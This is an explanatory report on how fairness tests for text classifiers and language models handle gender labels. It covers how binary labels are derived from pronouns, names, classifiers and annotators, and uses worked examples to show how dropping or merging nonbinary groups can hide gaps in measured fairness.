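# Binary and multi-valued gender labels in fairness tests on text: what two-group results can and cannot show

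## Group fairness measures and the binary gender label

Group fairness tests measure whether a computer system treats groups of people alike. Researchers who work on text apply them to classifiers, which sort texts into categories, and to language models, which produce text. The characteristic that defines the groups, called the sensitive attribute, is usually gender in this field. Most experiments record gender with a binary label, which has two values, in practice female and male. Multi-valued labels, which have three or more values, are rare. A binary label cannot record the gender of nonbinary people, whose gender is not exclusively woman or man.

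In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to depend less on a sensitive attribute. For gender they used Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies, each labeled with one of 28 occupations and one of two genders. An ordinary classifier scored 85.1 on their fairness scale, where 100 means no gap between women and men. Their method raised the score to 89.0, and accuracy stayed at about 82 percent. In their limitations section they write that gender can be an *n*-ary variable (one with any number of values), but that they tested only "men vs. women" "due to data availability". The method may well work for more groups, but the 89.0 score covers only two.

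### How the test works

A group fairness test needs a set of texts, the correct label of each text (Y), the label the system predicts (Ŷ), and the value of the sensitive attribute (A) for the text's author or the person it describes. The researcher splits the texts by A and calculates how often the system gives a certain result within each group. That figure is the group rate, and the difference between two group rates is the gap.

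*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines three criteria that compare different rates across groups. In the formulas below, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the probability of a positive prediction within group 0.

Demographic parity is the requirement that every group receive a given prediction equally often:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity looks only at cases that truly belong to the class. The share of them that the system assigns to the class is the true positive rate, and it has to be the same in every group:

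P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equalized odds is stricter. It adds the same condition for the false positive rate, the share of cases outside the class that the system wrongly puts into it:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

A classifier can satisfy one of these measures and fail the others. Suppose it has to pick out the surgeons from biographies of 100 women and 100 men, and 20 of the women and 40 of the men are surgeons. It correctly picks 15 of the female surgeons and 30 of the male surgeons. The true positive rate is 75 percent for both groups, so equal opportunity holds. It also wrongly picks 4 of the 80 women and 6 of the 60 men who are not surgeons. The false positive rate is therefore 5 percent for women and 10 percent for men, so equalized odds fails. In total, it picks 19 women and 36 men, a demographic parity gap of 17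 percentage points.

A perfect classifier would pick 20 women and 40 men here, so its demographic parity gap would be even larger. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, and also because a system can meet it by choosing qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match.

Leteno and colleagues compute the gap in true positive rate between women and men for each of 28 occupations. They square the gaps, average the squares and take the square root, then subtract the result, in percentage points, from 100 to get a fairness score. A score of 85.1 therefore means a typical gap of 14.9 points, and a score of 89.0 means a typical gap of 11.0 points.

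### Where the two values come from

Equalized odds does not require A to have two values. Hardt and colleagues first define it in a general form, which requires the prediction to be statistically independent of A among cases with the same true label. They note that this covers attributes "taking values in any space", but concentrate on the binary case because they think it contains the main conceptual and technical challenges. They also set sampling error aside, arguing that reasonably balanced binary data allow very accurate estimates. That seems justified for women and men in a large collection of biographies, but much less so for a group with forty members.

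The notation can hide who the groups are. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, notes that fairness papers often define A as the protected attribute, such as race or gender, with A = 1 for the privileged group and A ≠ 1 for the unprivileged group. If men are the privileged group, this definition, read literally, puts women and nonbinary people in one group, and the fairness measure can be computed whether or not they are combined.

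Data about people do not always fit into two classes, and there are three common ways to make them fit. Dropping leaves out everyone who is in neither class. Merging adds these people, as a group, to one of the two classes. For example, *Using sex and gender in survey adjustment* (2020) discusses counting nonbinary respondents with women, which in effect makes the classes "male" and "not male". Forced assignment gives each person one of the two labels individually, regardless of how that person would identify.

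*Using sex and gender in survey adjustment* reasons that society probably treats nonbinary people more like women than like men, so their answers should be closer to women's. Wang holds that the nonbinary category, by definition, should not be merged with the other genders.

Researchers routinely reduce other attributes to two groups too. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, looked at studies that use COMPAS, a US criminal justice dataset with six categories of race. Of the 59 publications that explain how race was handled, researchers dropped people from the data in 38, merged groups in 20 and kept the data unchanged in one. Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59.

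### What the label stands for

The letter A is supposed to stand for some fact about a person, but it is often unclear which one. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) uses "sex" to refer to physical characteristics such as chromosomes and genitalia. Gender identity is a person's own understanding of their gender. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from gender expression, which is how someone presents their gender, and from how other people perceive that person's gender. Transgender status is a separate fact. A transgender person's gender differs from the sex they were assigned at birth, but it may be woman, man or nonbinary, so a dataset can include transgender people without including anyone who is nonbinary.

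Language has genders of its own. Cao and Daumé III (2020), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, separate several kinds:

- Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes for the purpose of agreement. French has two such classes, and they cover tables and chairs as well as people. Most linguists hold that English has none.
- Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs."
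- Referential gender appears when a writer refers to a particular person, in English mostly through a pronoun: "she", "he", singular "they", or a neopronoun (a newer third-person pronoun such as "xe" or "ze").

A text shows the pronouns, names and gendered nouns used for a person. It shows the person's sex, transgender status or gender identity only if somebody states it, and the statement may be wrong.

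A pronoun is decent evidence of how a writer refers to someone, but it does not establish that person's gender. Cao and Daumé III give the example of men who go by "she" when performing in drag and "he" elsewhere. Singular "they" may refer to a nonbinary person or to someone whose gender the writer does not know. Names are weaker evidence than pronouns. Stańczak and Augenstein point out that Andrea is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English and German, and that many Chinese and Turkish first names are neutral. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) surveys the errors and ethical problems of inferring attributes such as gender from names.

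Readers also supply gender where the text has none. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will think of a woman. Cao and Daumé III tested how much annotators rely on gender cues by giving them Wikipedia passages and asking which of two names a pronoun referred to. When the researchers replaced "he" and "she" with gender-neutral pronouns, accuracy fell significantly. Removing gendered nouns or terms of address made no significant difference, though terms of address occurred in only 3 percent of the passages.

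Software can miss pronouns even when they appear in the text. The same researchers ran five systems for coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing, on 95 documents by and about transgender and nonbinary people. Every system detected at least 95 percent of the uses of "he" and "she". On average, the systems detected about 90 percent of the uses of "they" and about 13 percent of the neopronouns. Two systems detected no neopronouns.

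Some tests assume that people's bodies match the gendered words used for them. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) criticizes this assumption, which implies that someone with ovaries cannot be a "he". It is more careful to state exactly whose judgment the label records. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), "gender" means the category that a language model attributes to the imagined writer of a childlike text. The label can be girl, boy or non-binary, and the paper makes no claim about anyone's sex.

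In statistics, a "non-binary attribute" is any attribute with more than two values, such as race with six categories. A method that works for non-binary attributes may therefore never have been tested on data about nonbinary people. Adding a third gender value does not guarantee that it has been. Pinney and colleagues found papers whose extra category was "unisex" or mixed, including one on predicting clothing sizes, and they point out that the absence of gender is not a nonbinary identity. This report uses "multi-valued" for labels and "nonbinary" for people.

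### How common the binary label is

Stańczak and Augenstein reviewed 304 papers on gender bias in language processing, collected up to June 2021, and concluded that most treat gender as binary. They give no percentage, but other reviews do. Cao and Daumé III randomly sampled about 150 papers that mention "gender" from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. For *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) read 176 papers on gender bias in two rounds. Pinney and colleagues covered research on search engines and recommender systems. The most recent count, Ghosh and Wilson's *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), covers 189 papers on bias in AI from four major venues, and 151 of those papers study gender.

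| Review | Papers counted | Binary gender |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Daumé III | 84 that deal with social gender | 92.8% |
| Devinney and colleagues, first round | 126 collected in mid-2020 | 118 (93.6%) |
| Devinney and colleagues, second round | 50 published in 2020 and 2021 | 41 (82%) |
| Pinney and colleagues | 73 with a gender variable, 2017–2021 | 62 (85%) |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 151 on gender, 2014 to January 2025 | 138 (91%) |

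The figures are not independent, since most of these reviews draw at least partly on the ACL Anthology and probably include some of the same papers. The figures also measure slightly different things. Pinney and colleagues' count of 62 covers only papers that use two values without comment, and several of the other 11 acknowledge that gender is not binary but still use two values.

Two percentages in this literature are easy to misread. Cao and Daumé III report that only 5.6 percent of papers explicitly include nonbinary identities, but that is one paper out of the 18 on coreference resolution that deal with social gender. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* gives "over 93%" as the share of all 176 papers reviewed by Devinney and colleagues that treat gender as binary, but that figure covers only the first round. The share over both rounds is 159 of 176, or 90 percent.

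The fall from 93.6 to 82 percent between the two rounds may reflect improvement, but the second round had only 50 papers. Nine of them included more than two genders in their theory, and more than half of those nine had trouble doing so in practice, for instance because the data included few nonbinary people. The 91 percent in Ghosh and Wilson pools about ten years of work, so it cannot show whether practice improved over time.

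Ghosh and Wilson show that authors generally know about the problem. Of the 138 papers with binary gender, 114 name it as a limitation, usually explaining that the available labeled datasets have only two gender values. Leteno and colleagues are among the many researchers who use binary gender.

Papers from 2026 give similar reasons. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares language models with official US employment figures for 2025, which cover only women and men. *GKnow* (2026) keeps to two genders because most related work does and because the models it examines rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns. *Symphony of Bias* (2026), which studies the genders that models associate with musical instruments, uses two scores. One compares the models with earlier social science data and leaves out non-binary people because those data do. The other measures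 how far a model departs from equal shares for female, male and non-binary, so it doesn't need such data.

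## How a text is given a gender label

Few texts come with a record of anyone's gender, so researchers derive the label from something they can observe. Most use pronouns or first names. Others run software that guesses an author's gender from the wording, ask annotators to infer it from the text, or rely on what authors say about themselves. These methods differ in how they treat nonbinary people and in whether they record the gender of the person a text describes, its author, or anyone it mentions.

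### Pronouns

Bias in Bios, the dataset that Leteno and colleagues used, takes its gender labels from pronouns. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, explain how they built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages:

1. They searched for lines that start with two capitalized words, as a name does, followed by "is a" or "is an" and an occupation from the official US list. "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" fits the pattern.
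2. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and merged some job titles, so that an economics professor counts as a professor.
3. They ran the search on sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 and removed duplicates. Two biographies counted as the same if the first name, last name and occupation matched and the middle names did not conflict.
4. They read the subject's gender from the pronouns in the text.

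This left 397,340 biographies, ranging from 118,400 for professors to 1,406 for rappers. A classifier predicts the occupation from each biography after the first sentence, which names the occupation, is removed.

The argument for using pronouns to label gender is that people tend to write their own professional biographies, in the third person, and so choose the pronoun themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore refer to "(likely) self-identified binary gender", but they concede that they cannot be sure the subjects wrote the texts.

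Teams that want the data have to download the biographies again, and some are no longer available, so copies differ slightly in size. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, list the gender counts for a copy with 393,423 biographies. These are seven of the 28 occupations:

| Occupation | Female | Male | Share female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 53,290 | 64,820 | 45% |
| Physician | 19,579 | 18,986 | 51% |
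| Nurse | 17,236 | 1,735 | 91% |
| Surgeon | 1,972 | 11,301 | 15% |
| Software engineer | 1,089 | 5,817 | 16% |
| Dietitian | 3,689 | 289 | 93% |
| Rapper | 136 | 1,271 | 10% |

Across all occupations, the split is fairly even. In LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, a copy on the sharing site Hugging Face, 53.9 percent of the biographies are labelled male and 46.1 percent female. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, give nearly the same numbers, but almost certainly with the male and female column headings swapped. They list 11,637 female and 2,023 male surgeons, while De-Arteaga and colleagues report that women are 14.6 percent of the surgeons in their test data.

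Microsoft, which published the dataset's code, describes the gender field as "binary for simplicity, determined from the pronouns". Neither Microsoft nor De-Arteaga and colleagues explain what happened to biographies that use "they" or a neopronoun. Each is either missing from the dataset or has one of the two labels, perhaps because of a "he" or "she" that refers to somebody else. To study biographies with nonbinary pronouns, Cheng and Mackey (2021) collected a small new set for *Social Norm Bias*.

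The two values also shaped the experiments. To test how much a classifier relies on explicit gender cues, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the subject's first name and eleven words, including "he", "she", "his", "her", "mr" and "ms". "They" and "their" are not on the list, so a biography that uses "they" would keep its pronouns in the version meant to be neutral. In another test, the researchers removed first names and swapped the remaining cues, such as "he" for "she" and vice versa. This changed between 4.6 and 12.2 percent of the predictions, depending on the classifier. "They" has no opposite, so researchers testing three groups would first have to decide which swaps to make.

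The simplest of their classifiers recognized 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female surgeons. More precisely, these are the rates for surgeons whose biographies use "he" and surgeons whose biographies use "she". *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) describes its results on the same data as gaps between sets of pronouns, which seems more accurate.

*MultiContrievers* (2024) reports a check of 20 random biographies from Bias in Bios, in which the researchers agreed with the gender label every time. This is reassuring, but with only 20 biographies, a dataset with one wrong label in ten would pass the same check about 12 percent of the time. A reader who sees only "she" in a biography also cannot tell that its subject is nonbinary.

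Saran and George state their pronoun rule more fully in *Bias Aware AI*, a student report on Wikipedia biographies and newspaper obituaries. They label a text male if it has more masculine than feminine pronouns, and female if it has more feminine ones. They say they excluded nonbinary people, but a pronoun count alone cannot reliably do that. For example, if a biography calls its subject "they" throughout and mentions the subject's mother once as "her", it has one feminine pronoun and no masculine ones, so it is labelled female.

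Counting words such as "he" and "her" works very well for labelling texts about women and men. *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) uses gender labels that Bamman and Smith had produced this way for Wikipedia biographies. When they checked 500 random biographies, they found that the method had made no wrong assignments (100 percent precision) but had missed a few people (97.6 percent recall). Counting "they" as a third option would be harder, because the word also refers to groups. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* that language models have trouble telling the singular use from the plural.

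Instead of counting, some projects use a database that already records each person's gender. *Wikigender* (2022) uses such a dataset for English Wikipedia biographies. The dataset has nine gender categories, and the study kept two because the others together made up less than 1 percent of the entries. One of the dropped categories was "transgender", so the study probably lost some transgender women and men as well as nonbinary people. Even very large datasets can contain very few nonbinary labels. One Wikipedia dataset in *MultiContrievers* has about 180 among 6 million examples.

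### First names

When researchers have only a list of names, such as those on scientific papers, they usually apply a majority rule, using birth records to give each name the gender of most children who have it. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) did this with US baby names, labelling a name male if more than half of the children with that name were boys, and female otherwise. If 60 girls and 40 boys share a name, it counts as female, and all 40 boys get the wrong label.

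Close cases like this are rare. Romanov and colleagues found that for 98 percent of the names, boys were either more than 70 percent or less than 30 percent of the children. But this is a share of names, so a few common ambiguous names could still affect many people. They give the example of a woman named Alex, whom a method that infers gender from names may label as a man. They add that people should generally report their own gender.

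The majority rule also assigns labels to nonbinary people, and those labels are always wrong. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, cite a 2023 study by Lockhart and colleagues, who asked 19,924 scholars about their identities and compared the answers with the output of several name tools. Every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. Better name statistics would not have prevented these errors, because the tools could output only "female" or "male".

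One way to soften the majority rule is to add a class for ambiguous names. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) labels first names from the US, the Canadian province of Alberta and France, separately for each birth year. A name is neutral if girls and boys each make up at least 10 percent of the children who received it that year, female if at least 85 percent are girls, and male if at least 85 percent are boys. These conditions overlap, so a name with 87 percent girls counts as both neutral and female. In the paper's example, five girls and fifteen boys are named Harry in the same year. Boys are 75 percent, so Harry is neutral, whereas the majority rule would label it male.

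You and colleagues then asked five language models to classify names as male, female or neutral, without giving them any examples. For comparison, they trained smaller models such as BERT on part of the labeled names. The test sets had equal numbers of male, female and neutral names. These are the percentages of US names that each model classified correctly:

| Model | Male names | Female names | Neutral names |
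|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.6 | 96.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 13.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.7 | 30.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 64.6 | 85.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 99.7 |
| BERT, trained on the task | 84.5 | 89.3 | 90.6 |

You and colleagues report that most language models correctly label over 80 percent of male and female names but under 40 percent of neutral ones. That holds for three of the five models here. Llama 2 is an exception only because it answered "neutral" almost every time, which does not show that it can identify neutral names. BERT's result is more informative because it shows that a model can learn this definition of "neutral". The other models' poor scores may therefore be partly due to a lack of information about how You and colleagues defined the category. All of these models are old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

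The gender associated with a name can also change over time. Victory was a male name in 1933, a female name in 2000 and a neutral one in 2016. But adding the birth year made most of the language models worse at identifying neutral names. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on these names fell from 30.0 to 7.0 percent on the US data.

The neutral class describes how parents use a name, but it is easily mistaken for a nonbinary class. Most people with a neutral name are women or men, and a nonbinary person may well have a name that nearly all parents give to girls. You and colleagues say the label does not reflect a person's true gender identity and is useful only in the aggregate. A gap between people with neutral names and people with male names would therefore show very little about how a system treats nonbinary people.

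A tool can also return no label. Pipal and colleagues studied this with 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters. They deliberately included many names that both women and men have, and took the gender shares for each name from company records on about 30 million shareholders. They compared Genderize.io, a commercial service that relies on name frequencies, with several language models.

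Genderize.io labeled 79.3 percent of the names and agreed with the majority gender for 70.4 percent of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled only 8.2 percent, answering "Unknown" for the rest, and agreed with the majority for 85.1 percent of the names it labeled. On the 735 names that both tools labeled, each scored 85.4 percent, so Haiku's advantage came entirely from leaving out harder names. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 28.4 percent of the names and scored higher than Genderize.io on the names both labeled, with 87.7 percent against 80.9 percent.

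No tool can do much with the most ambiguous names. Even correctly choosing the majority gender for every name would be right for only 55.5 percent of the people who have them, and the tools were right for between 50.9 and 52.0 percent. Declining to assign a gender seems reasonable in such cases. But "Unknown" means that the name is uninformative, and the people with this label are mostly women and men. If researchers leave them out, they exclude people because of their names, while a nonbinary person with a clearly female name stays in the data as a woman.

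### Software that guesses the author's gender

Pronouns in a biography indicate the gender of its subject. For a comment or a blog post, researchers and companies may instead want to know the author's gender, and some use programs that guess it from the wording. Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2023) tested three of these programs in *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*. uClassify returns female or male. Readable can also return "neutral". HackerFactor's Gender Guesser, which uses fixed weights for certain words, can return female, male, a weak version of either, or "unknown".

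The audit needed texts by authors of known gender, and the researchers took them from two platforms:

- From Reddit they took 660,000 comments in twelve forums, with 240,000 comments each for men and women and 180,000 for nonbinary people. The authors of just over 20 percent of the comments had stated their gender. For the rest, the researchers used the forum: a comment in a women's forum counts as a woman's.
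- From Tumblr they took 2.05 million posts in 2,588 blogs, of which 230 belong to men, 688 to women and 1,670 to nonbinary people. Here the label comes from the gender or the pronouns in the blogger's profile.

The Tumblr labels look more reliable than the Reddit labels. Jaiswal and colleagues say that only members of the group in question write in these Reddit forums, but they report no check of this, and anyone can comment in most public forums.

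The tools did poorly on texts by women and men. Overall accuracy ranged from 47.8 to 56.8 percent on Reddit and from 41.6 to 52.2 percent on Tumblr, although the claimed accuracy of Readable and HackerFactor is 70 percent. On Reddit, uClassify correctly labeled 95.1 percent of the women's comments but only 13.4 percent of the men's.

The tools mostly labeled the nonbinary authors' texts female. uClassify gave that label to more than 91 percent of the texts, and Readable to more than 47 percent. Readable labeled about 18 percent of the texts "neutral" on Reddit and 16.5 percent on Tumblr, while HackerFactor labeled less than 2 percent "unknown". HackerFactor's most common label was male on one platform and female on the other, but the detailed results and the list of conclusions contradict each other about which platform was which.

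Jaiswal and colleagues take this as a sign that the tools reproduce a stereotype of nonbinary people as effeminate. The figures for uClassify do not really support that, because it labeled the great majority of comments from every group female. It has only two labels and correctly labeled 13.4 percent of men's comments on Reddit, so it must have labeled the other 86.6 percent female, compared with over 91 percent for nonbinary people and 95 percent for women. The audit does show that forced assignment gives every nonbinary author a wrong label, and that the choice of tool largely determines which one.

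The researchers also trained a BERT model to choose among male, female and nonbinary, and tested it in several ways:

| Training texts | Test texts | Accuracy, all authors | Accuracy, nonbinary authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 84.4% | 93% |
| Tumblr | Tumblr | 67.1% | 66% |
| Reddit | Tumblr | 37% | 32.8% |
| Tumblr | Reddit | about 38% | 75% |
| Tumblr, then 5,000 Reddit comments per group | Reddit | 77% | 90% |

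The first and last rows are impressive, and Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that a simple model can be fair to nonbinary authors. But the model's accuracy depends heavily on training with texts from the same platform. Without them, accuracy was 37 or 38 percent. A model that labeled every text male, or every text female, would reach 36 percent, since each of these groups wrote 240,000 of the 660,000 texts. The 75 percent for nonbinary authors in the fourth row is less encouraging than it looks, because the same model correctly labeled only about 24 percent of the women and probably gave the nonbinary label to a great many people.

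A likely explanation is that the model learned what people in each forum talk about. The Reddit comments by nonbinary authors that the paper prints as examples all discuss pronouns or gender identity. This makes the authors easy to recognize, but they would be harder to recognize in a forum about cooking. ChatGPT's results also support this explanation. Without any training on the data, it recognized 87.8 percent of the nonbinary authors in a sample of Reddit comments and 48.2 percent in a sample of Tumblr posts.

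### Readers' tags and self-report

Human readers can supply labels too. The best-known example in research on toxic language is Civil Comments, a public collection of nearly two million comments from news sites. Annotators rated how toxic each comment is and, for about 450,000 of them, also marked which groups of people the comment mentions. The gender tags are male, female, transgender and other gender, and one comment can have several. Each tag's value is the share of annotators who saw a mention, so researchers have to choose a cutoff, often one half.

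These tags go beyond the binary label, but they do not sort comments into three separate groups. A comment about a transgender woman could be tagged "transgender", "female" or both, depending on the reader. Nonbinary people have no tag of their own and would presumably come under "other gender". The tags also do not describe the author, so a hostile comment about transgender people gets the same tag as a transgender person's account of their own life.

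Two well-known later uses of the data lose the smaller tags. A 2019 competition on the site Kaggle scored systems only on identities with more than 500 test examples, which kept male and female and left out transgender and other gender. WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks, has separate groups for male and female and a single LGBTQ group that mixes gender with sexual orientation. (Researchers who need equal numbers for every group often write their own sentences and vary the identity word instead.)

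Annotators can also label people rather than texts. In another part of their study, Pipal and colleagues had a research assistant record the gender of 300 political scientists from their public profiles. A second person repeated this for 75 of them, and the two agreed in 97.1 percent of the cases where they could tell. This agreement shows that both people got the same impression from the same profiles. Pipal and colleagues note that the labels record perceived gender, not what the scholars would say about themselves. Each name tool matched the assistant's labels for at least 97 percent of the scholars it labeled. The tools scored far lower on the Chinese names, so a tool's accuracy in one study is a poor guide to its accuracy on a different set of people.

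Only self-report can identify a nonbinary author whose text gives no hint of their gender. The Tumblr profiles come close to self-report, but Jaiswal and colleagues treat a blogger's stated pronouns as equivalent to a stated gender. Most text datasets have no self-reports, and privacy law limits how far researchers can collect them.

### One comment, several labels

Suppose a nonbinary person named Emma posts the comment "My brother is a nurse and he loves the job." The methods above would give it these labels:

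| Method | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun count | "he" | male |
| Majority rule for names | Emma | female |
| Author classifier with two answers | wording | female or male |
| Annotator's tag | "brother", "he" | male |
| Self-report | Emma's own statement | nonbinary |

Of these methods, only the name rule and the author classifier give a wrong label by their own standards. The pronoun and the tag refer to the brother, and the other labels refer to Emma.

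The source of the labels determines what a gap calculated from them measures. Suppose a filter for toxic comments sometimes blocks harmless ones. Researchers can use annotators' tags to measure whether it wrongly blocks more comments about women than about men, and self-reports to measure whether it wrongly blocks more comments by women than by men. The filter could do well on one test and badly on the other. If it reacts to the word "transgender", for instance, it will block harmless comments about transgender people regardless of who wrote them, but it may never block a transgender author's comments about football. Researchers therefore cannot use a result from Civil Comments, which annotators tagged, as evidence about authors, and they cannot use either kind of result as evidence about a gap between "she" and "he" biographies.

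Two sets of labels meant to record the same fact can still produce different gaps, because labeling errors mix the groups. Suppose a system's true positive rate is 80 percent for women and 60 percent for men, a gap of 20 points. If 10 percent of the people in each labeled group belong to the other group, and the system treats them like the rest of their true group, the measured rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78 percent for people labeled as women and 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 80 = 62 percent for those labeled as men. The measured gap is then 16 points, though the system is the same.

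Pipal and colleagues measured such errors on real data, for race rather than gender. They used tools to infer the race of about 20,000 North Carolina voters, who had also reported it themselves. Treating each tool's best guess as the truth understated the difference between White and Black voters in Democratic registration by 36 to 65 percent. Errors can also make a difference look larger than it is. The White voters were on average 4.3 years older than the Black voters, and Claude Haiku's labels overstated that difference by 6.0 years, mostly because the Black voters it labeled "Unknown" were older than average.

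## What dropping, merging or separating groups does to a measured gap

Suppose a classifier has to find the surgeons in a large set of biographies, 10,000 of which describe surgeons. Of these, 4,900 are women, 5,000 are men and 100 are nonbinary. The classifier finds 3,920 of the women, 4,100 of the men and 60 of the nonbinary people, so its true positive rates are 80, 82 and 60 percent. These numbers are invented, and they leave out sampling error, which would matter a lot for a group of 100.

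The classifier is the same in every row of this table. Only the researchers' treatment of the 100 nonbinary surgeons differs:

| Nonbinary surgeons | Women's class | Men's class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 80.0% | 82.0% | 2.0 points |
| Merged with women | 79.6% | 82.0% | 2.4 points |
| Merged with men | 80.0% | 81.6% | 1.6 points |
| Forced assignment, half to each class | 79.8% | 81.8% | 2.0 points |
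| Kept separate, at 60.0% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 22.0 points (largest of three) |

The classifier misses 40 percent of the nonbinary surgeons, at least twice the share it misses in the other groups, but none of the four two-class gaps shows this. Merging the nonbinary surgeons with the men makes the classifier look fairer than dropping them does, because it lowers the men's rate, which is the higher of the two.

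The row for forced assignment is based on the assumption that 50 nonbinary surgeons get each label and that the classifier finds 30 of each 50. In practice, the same words in a biography may affect both the label and the classifier's prediction. If all 60 nonbinary surgeons it finds were labeled "male" and all 40 it misses were labeled "female", the gap would be 2.9 points. If those labels were swapped, the gap would be 1.1 points.

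The fairness score that Leteno and colleagues use would barely change either. If all 28 occupations had these rates, the score would be 98.0 with nonbinary people dropped, 97.6 with them merged with women and 98.4 with them merged with men. A score based on the largest gap among the three groups would be 78.0.

### How merging moves a rate

Let r be the rate of the original class, q the newcomers' rate, and s the newcomers' share of the enlarged class. The merged rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares:

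merged rate = (1 − s) × r + s × q = r + s × (q − r)

Merging a group into a class shifts the class's rate by the group's share of the merged class times the difference between the group's rate and the class's original rate. When the 100 nonbinary surgeons join the 4,900 women, they make up 2 percent of the merged class. Their rate is 20 points lower than the women's, so the class rate falls by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. If they join the men instead, they make up 1.96 percent of the merged class and their rate is 22 points lower than the men's, so the class rate also falls by about 0.4 points.

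Nonbinary surgeons make up such a small share of the class merged with women that the measured gap can vary by only 2 points, whatever the classifier does. If it found none of them, the merged class's rate would be 78.4 percent and the gap 3.6 points. If it found all of them, the rate would be 80.4 percent and the gap 1.6 points.

Merging a larger nonbinary group with the men can erase the gap or reverse it. With 500 nonbinary surgeons and the same 60 percent rate, merging them with the 5,000 men would lower the class's rate to exactly 80 percent, the same as the women's, and the gap would disappear. With 1,000, the merged class would have a rate of 78.3 percent, and the classifier would seem to do worse on men than on women, even though it does slightly better on men.

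Nonbinary people make up a large share of some datasets. In the Tumblr data that Jaiswal and colleagues collected, merging the nonbinary people's blogs with the women's would produce a class that is 71 percent nonbinary, so calling its rate the women's rate would be wrong.

The relevant share also depends on the fairness criterion. It is the share among actual surgeons for the true positive rate, among people who are not surgeons for the false positive rate, and among all biographies for demographic parity. Merging the same people can therefore change the gap noticeably under one criterion and hardly at all under another. If a paper states only how many nonbinary people the whole dataset contains, readers cannot work out the shift for a particular occupation.

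### What a merged rate leaves open

Now suppose a paper reports only that the classifier found 3,980 of the 5,000 surgeons who are women or nonbinary, a rate of 79.6 percent, and that 100 of them are nonbinary. A reader who wants to know how the nonbinary surgeons fared cannot work it out. All of these results fit the report:

| Nonbinary surgeons found | Women found | Nonbinary rate | Women's rate |
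|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 3,980 of 4,900 | 0% | 81.2% |
| 60 of 100 | 3,920 of 4,900 | 60% | 80.0% |
| 80 of 100 | 3,900 of 4,900 | 80% | 79.6% |
| 100 of 100 | 3,880 of 4,900 | 100% | 79.2% |

The merged rate gives the women's rate to within about 2 points, but the nonbinary rate could still be anything from 0 to 100 percent. For a group with a 2 percent share, a merged rate narrows the range of possible rates only if it is below 2 percent or above 98 percent. At 99 percent, for example, the classifier missed at most 50 of the 5,000 people, so it must have found at least 50 of the 100 nonbinary surgeons.

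If the paper also gives the women's separate rate, the reader can turn the rule around:

q = r + (merged rate − r) / s

With the exact figures, this is 0.80 + (0.796 − 0.80) / 0.02 = 0.60, the correct rate. But dividing by 0.02 multiplies any rounding error by fifty. If the paper rounds to whole percentages, both rates appear as 80 percent, and the nonbinary rate could be anything from about 30 to 100 percent, which is too wide a range to be useful.

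Dropping a group is worse than merging it with another, because the results then usually contain no information about it. Readers could still compute the group's rate if the paper gave the group sizes and an overall rate that included everyone, with enough decimal places, but researchers who drop a group usually leave it out of the overall rate too.

Merging groups cannot widen the largest gap between them, because a merged rate always lies between the rates it averages. If the rates of all three groups are within 5 points of one another, any two classes formed by merging them will also be within 5 points. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) shows a similar result for ratios between the rates of groups defined by several attributes at once. A limit on these ratios that holds for fine groups, such as Black women and white men, also holds for the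 coarser groups formed by ignoring an attribute. But a small gap between merged classes does not rule out a large one between the separate groups. In the example, the gap is 1.6 points between merged classes and 22 points between separate groups.

### Summary measures for three or more groups

Two groups have one pairwise gap, three have three, four have six, and *k* groups have k(k − 1)/2. Researchers who want a single number have to choose a summary measure, and *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) breaks that choice into steps. One step is deciding whether to compare each group with every other group or with an average. Another is deciding how to combine the differences, for instance by adding them or taking the largest. An optional step gives some differences more weight than others.

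These are three common results, with their values for the example:

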